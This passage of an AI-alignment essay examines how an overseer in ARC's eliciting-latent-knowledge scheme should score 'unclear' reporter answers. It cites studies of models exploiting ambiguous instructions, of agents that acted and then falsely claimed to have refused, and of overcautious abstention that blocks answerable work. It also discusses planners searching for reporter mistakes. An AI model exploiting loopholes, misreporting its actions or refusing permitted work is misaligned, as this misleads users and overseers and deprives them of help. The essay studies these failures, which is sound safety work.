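Suppose there are a million possible plans. Under the familiar ones, at least 2 per cent of patients will die, so none can score above 98 per cent. But one plan in a thousand puts nearly every patient into a strange state of suspension, in which it is unclear whether they are alive, and scores 99.9 per cent. The highest-scoring plan will therefore always be one of these thousand strange ones, even though a plan picked at random would almost certainly be familiar and nobody wanted the patients in that state. If "unclear" counts as no, the strange plans score almost nothing.

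Language models can already use unclear wording in this way. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models to keep as many gold rings or other objects as they could, but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one. In another test, models had to apply a tax rule of the form "A and B or C", which can be read in two ways. When Choi and colleagues swapped the tax rates, some of the stronger models tended to switch to whichever reading saved money.

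Not every model exploited the loopholes, and the researchers had given the models a goal that conflicted with the user's. But a planner that looks for the highest score has a similar conflict whenever the score rewards unclear outcomes. Teaching the planner what the overseer meant wouldn't be enough, since Llama exploited loopholes even though it could identify what the user meant.

Counting "unclear" as no removes this reward, but the planner can still gain from the reporter's mistakes. If the reporter wrongly answers "yes" for one in every thousand strange plans, a search through a thousand of them has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. The strict rule therefore works only if the reporter recognises unclear cases very reliably, and the mirrored dog example gives reason to doubt that it can.

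### Models that decline to answer

Experiments on language models show how often current training produces systems that decline when they should, though they don't test ARC's kind of reporter, which would read a predictor's internal state. Unclear instructions are among the hardest cases. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave 6,069 instructions with images to six models acting as robot planners. The models declined 41.3 per cent of the instructions that referred to an absent object, but only 2.6 per cent of those that could have referred to more than one object. More reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to decline. Similarly, *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average.

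*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair had a task the model should carry out and a slightly altered version it should refuse or ask about. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5 per cent of pairs. On average, models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have carried out and held back correctly on 59.1 per cent of the others. When the altered instruction was ambiguous, no model got more than 53.3 per cent of the pairs right.

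The models were hardly more careful when a mistake would change something in the world, refusing about 63 per cent of those altered tasks and 62 per cent of the ones that only asked for information. In 2.6 per cent of the runs in which they should have held back, they acted first and then claimed to have refused. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. ARC's arrangement has an advantage here because the reporter answers questions about a predicted future before anyone carries out the plan.

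A model can also decline so often that the overseer learns little from its refusals. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with an option to abstain. They then replaced each right answer with another wrong one. The table shows how often four of the models abstained.

| Model | Right answer available | Right answer removed |
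|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Across all eight models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. If half the questions in a set had no right answer available, a question on which Fable abstained would have about a 57 per cent chance of being one of them, up from 50 per cent. For Astra, the chance would be 54 per cent. Terra never abstained when a right answer was available, so its abstentions would be stronger evidence that there was none, but it would fail to abstain on more than 98 per cent of the questions without one.

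Some of these abstentions may have been honest. The models had to answer without seeing the research papers, and a model that doesn't know the correct answer can't easily tell that the answer is missing from the list. No Arctic expert checked the questions. Every question had an answer in the research, so the test doesn't show whether a model can distinguish a question whose answer it doesn't know from one that has no settled answer.

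The way tests are scored explains part of the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model always does at least as well by guessing. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *t*, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above *t* (above 75 per cent if *t* is 0.75).

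This resembles the overseer's choice of *u*, but the two numbers should be set separately. Developers want to reward a reporter for correctly answering "unclear", but they don't want to reward a planner for choosing plans that make the answer unclear. If a single score trained both, a generous reward for correct "unclear" answers would also encourage such plans.

### When the unclear case is harmless

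ARC's claim that something must have gone wrong is most plausible when people would otherwise have been fine. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilators began to keep some patients breathing after their brains had stopped working, and doctors disagreed about whether these patients were alive. Something had gone wrong for them, but the ventilators hadn't caused it. Counting "unclear" as "no" wouldn't have led an overseer to reject ventilators, because these patients would clearly have been dead without them, and the machines clearly saved many others.

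An implant for people who are already fairly healthy is a harder case. Suppose it stores new memories so well that people stop relying on their own brains for them. It may be unclear whether someone who can't recall yesterday without a device has a healthy memory. If the implant is reliable and they are glad to have it, the only problem may be that the term "healthy memory" used to assume a memory without devices. An overseer who counted "unclear" as "no" would reject a useful invention.

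Training AI systems to be cautious can also make them less useful. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 3B, a small model trained to abstain, correctly declined 87.7 per cent of the time when it should have, but attempted only 73.1 per cent of the questions it could have answered. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined just as reliably while attempting 78.7 per cent. Another method, Trust-Align, reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's answer accuracy from 57.9 to 24.5 per cent. By contrast, the penalty for unnecessary reasoning that Tsvilodub and colleagues used didn't reduce their models' ability to answer. Caution therefore doesn't always make a model less useful, but developers have to check both how cautious and how useful it is.

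### Rivals who accept unclear plans

Refusing useful plans matters more if others accept them. If caution reduces an organisation's growth from 10 per cent a year to 8, a rival that started at the same size will be about 73 per cent larger after thirty years. Christiano and colleagues say the main priority is to ensure that people who develop slowly and conservatively can stay competitive and relevant.

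Their hope rests partly on an idea Christiano discussed in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is roughly that people with aligned AI can gain as much influence over the future as an unaligned AI with similar resources by copying the strategy it would use. Critics object that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An unaligned AI could also start a pandemic or remove the oxygen from the air, which would harm people far more than it would harm the AI.

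An overseer who refuses unclear plans also gives up some strategies, though perhaps not the most important ones. ARC's questions are about people, and an AI could use very strange machines to earn money or defend a city while the inhabitants led ordinary lives. Even if nobody understood the machines, the question of whether the inhabitants were alive would still have a clear answer. The overseer loses most when the advantage comes from changing people themselves, for example if a rival's workers all have the memory implant.

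### Unclear states that people pass through

Some goals may be reachable only through an unfamiliar state. To repair a damaged aorta, surgeons sometimes cool a patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation. For perhaps half an hour, the patient has no heartbeat and no measurable brain activity, then usually wakes up. Before anyone had tried this, people might reasonably have disagreed about whether the patient was alive throughout. An overseer who required the patient to be clearly alive at every moment would have rejected the operation.

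The overseer could ask only about the following day, when the patient should be clearly well. ARC's chain allows this, since people may leave their decisions to a patient who has woken up. But an AI could misuse this permission by freezing everyone and predicting that they will wake up clearly well in a thousand years. The prediction might be true, but nobody could check it in time to object. A deadline would help. For example, the overseer could require that any unclear state end within a day and that doctors be able to end it sooner. This would rule out some good plans, perhaps including a long journey through space, but the overseer could extend the deadline after shorter trials had gone well.

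### When a clear "yes" isn't enough

Counting "unclear" as "no" gives a planner a reason to avoid situations where the answer would be unclear. The easiest way to do that for "Are they healthy and happy?" may be to prevent anything new from happening, by banning unfamiliar medicines and keeping people away from ideas that might change them. Everyone in such a world could be clearly alive, healthy and happy, but they wouldn't have the room to grow that ARC's argument requires. A clear "yes" also doesn't rule out subtle manipulation, as the paperclip advertisement shows.

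The overseer can ask more questions, such as whether people can leave, learn what the AI has done, and switch it off. These are better questions than whether people are "free", which is unclear in many ordinary lives. How someone asks a question can also affect whether a model detects a problem with it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. The models gave made-up answers 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what such a concept meant, but 16.2 per cent when asked whether it existed. An overseer would do well to ask whether "neural balance" exists before asking whether a treatment has improved a patient's.

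But an overseer who demands a clear yes to every question will reject more good plans. If a good plan has a 98 per cent chance of a clear yes on each of twenty unrelated questions, it has only about a 67 per cent chance of passing them all. It would often be better to treat "unclear" as a reason to ask another question. In the brain disease example, the overseer could ask whether removing the device would return a patient to their condition before treatment, and whether the patient could still ask for this. Suppose both answers are clearly yes for 330 of Plan B's 390 unclear patients, and the overseer decides that this is good enough. B then has 930 acceptable outcomes to A's 900, even if the remaining 60 unclear cases count as failures.

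Asking about causes, as with the swapped chair, would also show how much of a patient's recovery was due to the device. Keeping people in familiar conditions, as ARC suggests for the atmosphere, would prevent many unclear cases. For the memory implant, this might mean giving it only to a few volunteers until people have learned how to judge the results.

Follow-up questions add a risk, because an overseer who keeps rewording a question until a plan passes gives a bad plan many chances. If a bad plan had a 5 per cent chance of passing each version, it would have about a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of twenty independent versions. The overseer should therefore decide in advance which answers would be good enough, and keep some questions out of the score the planner is optimizing.
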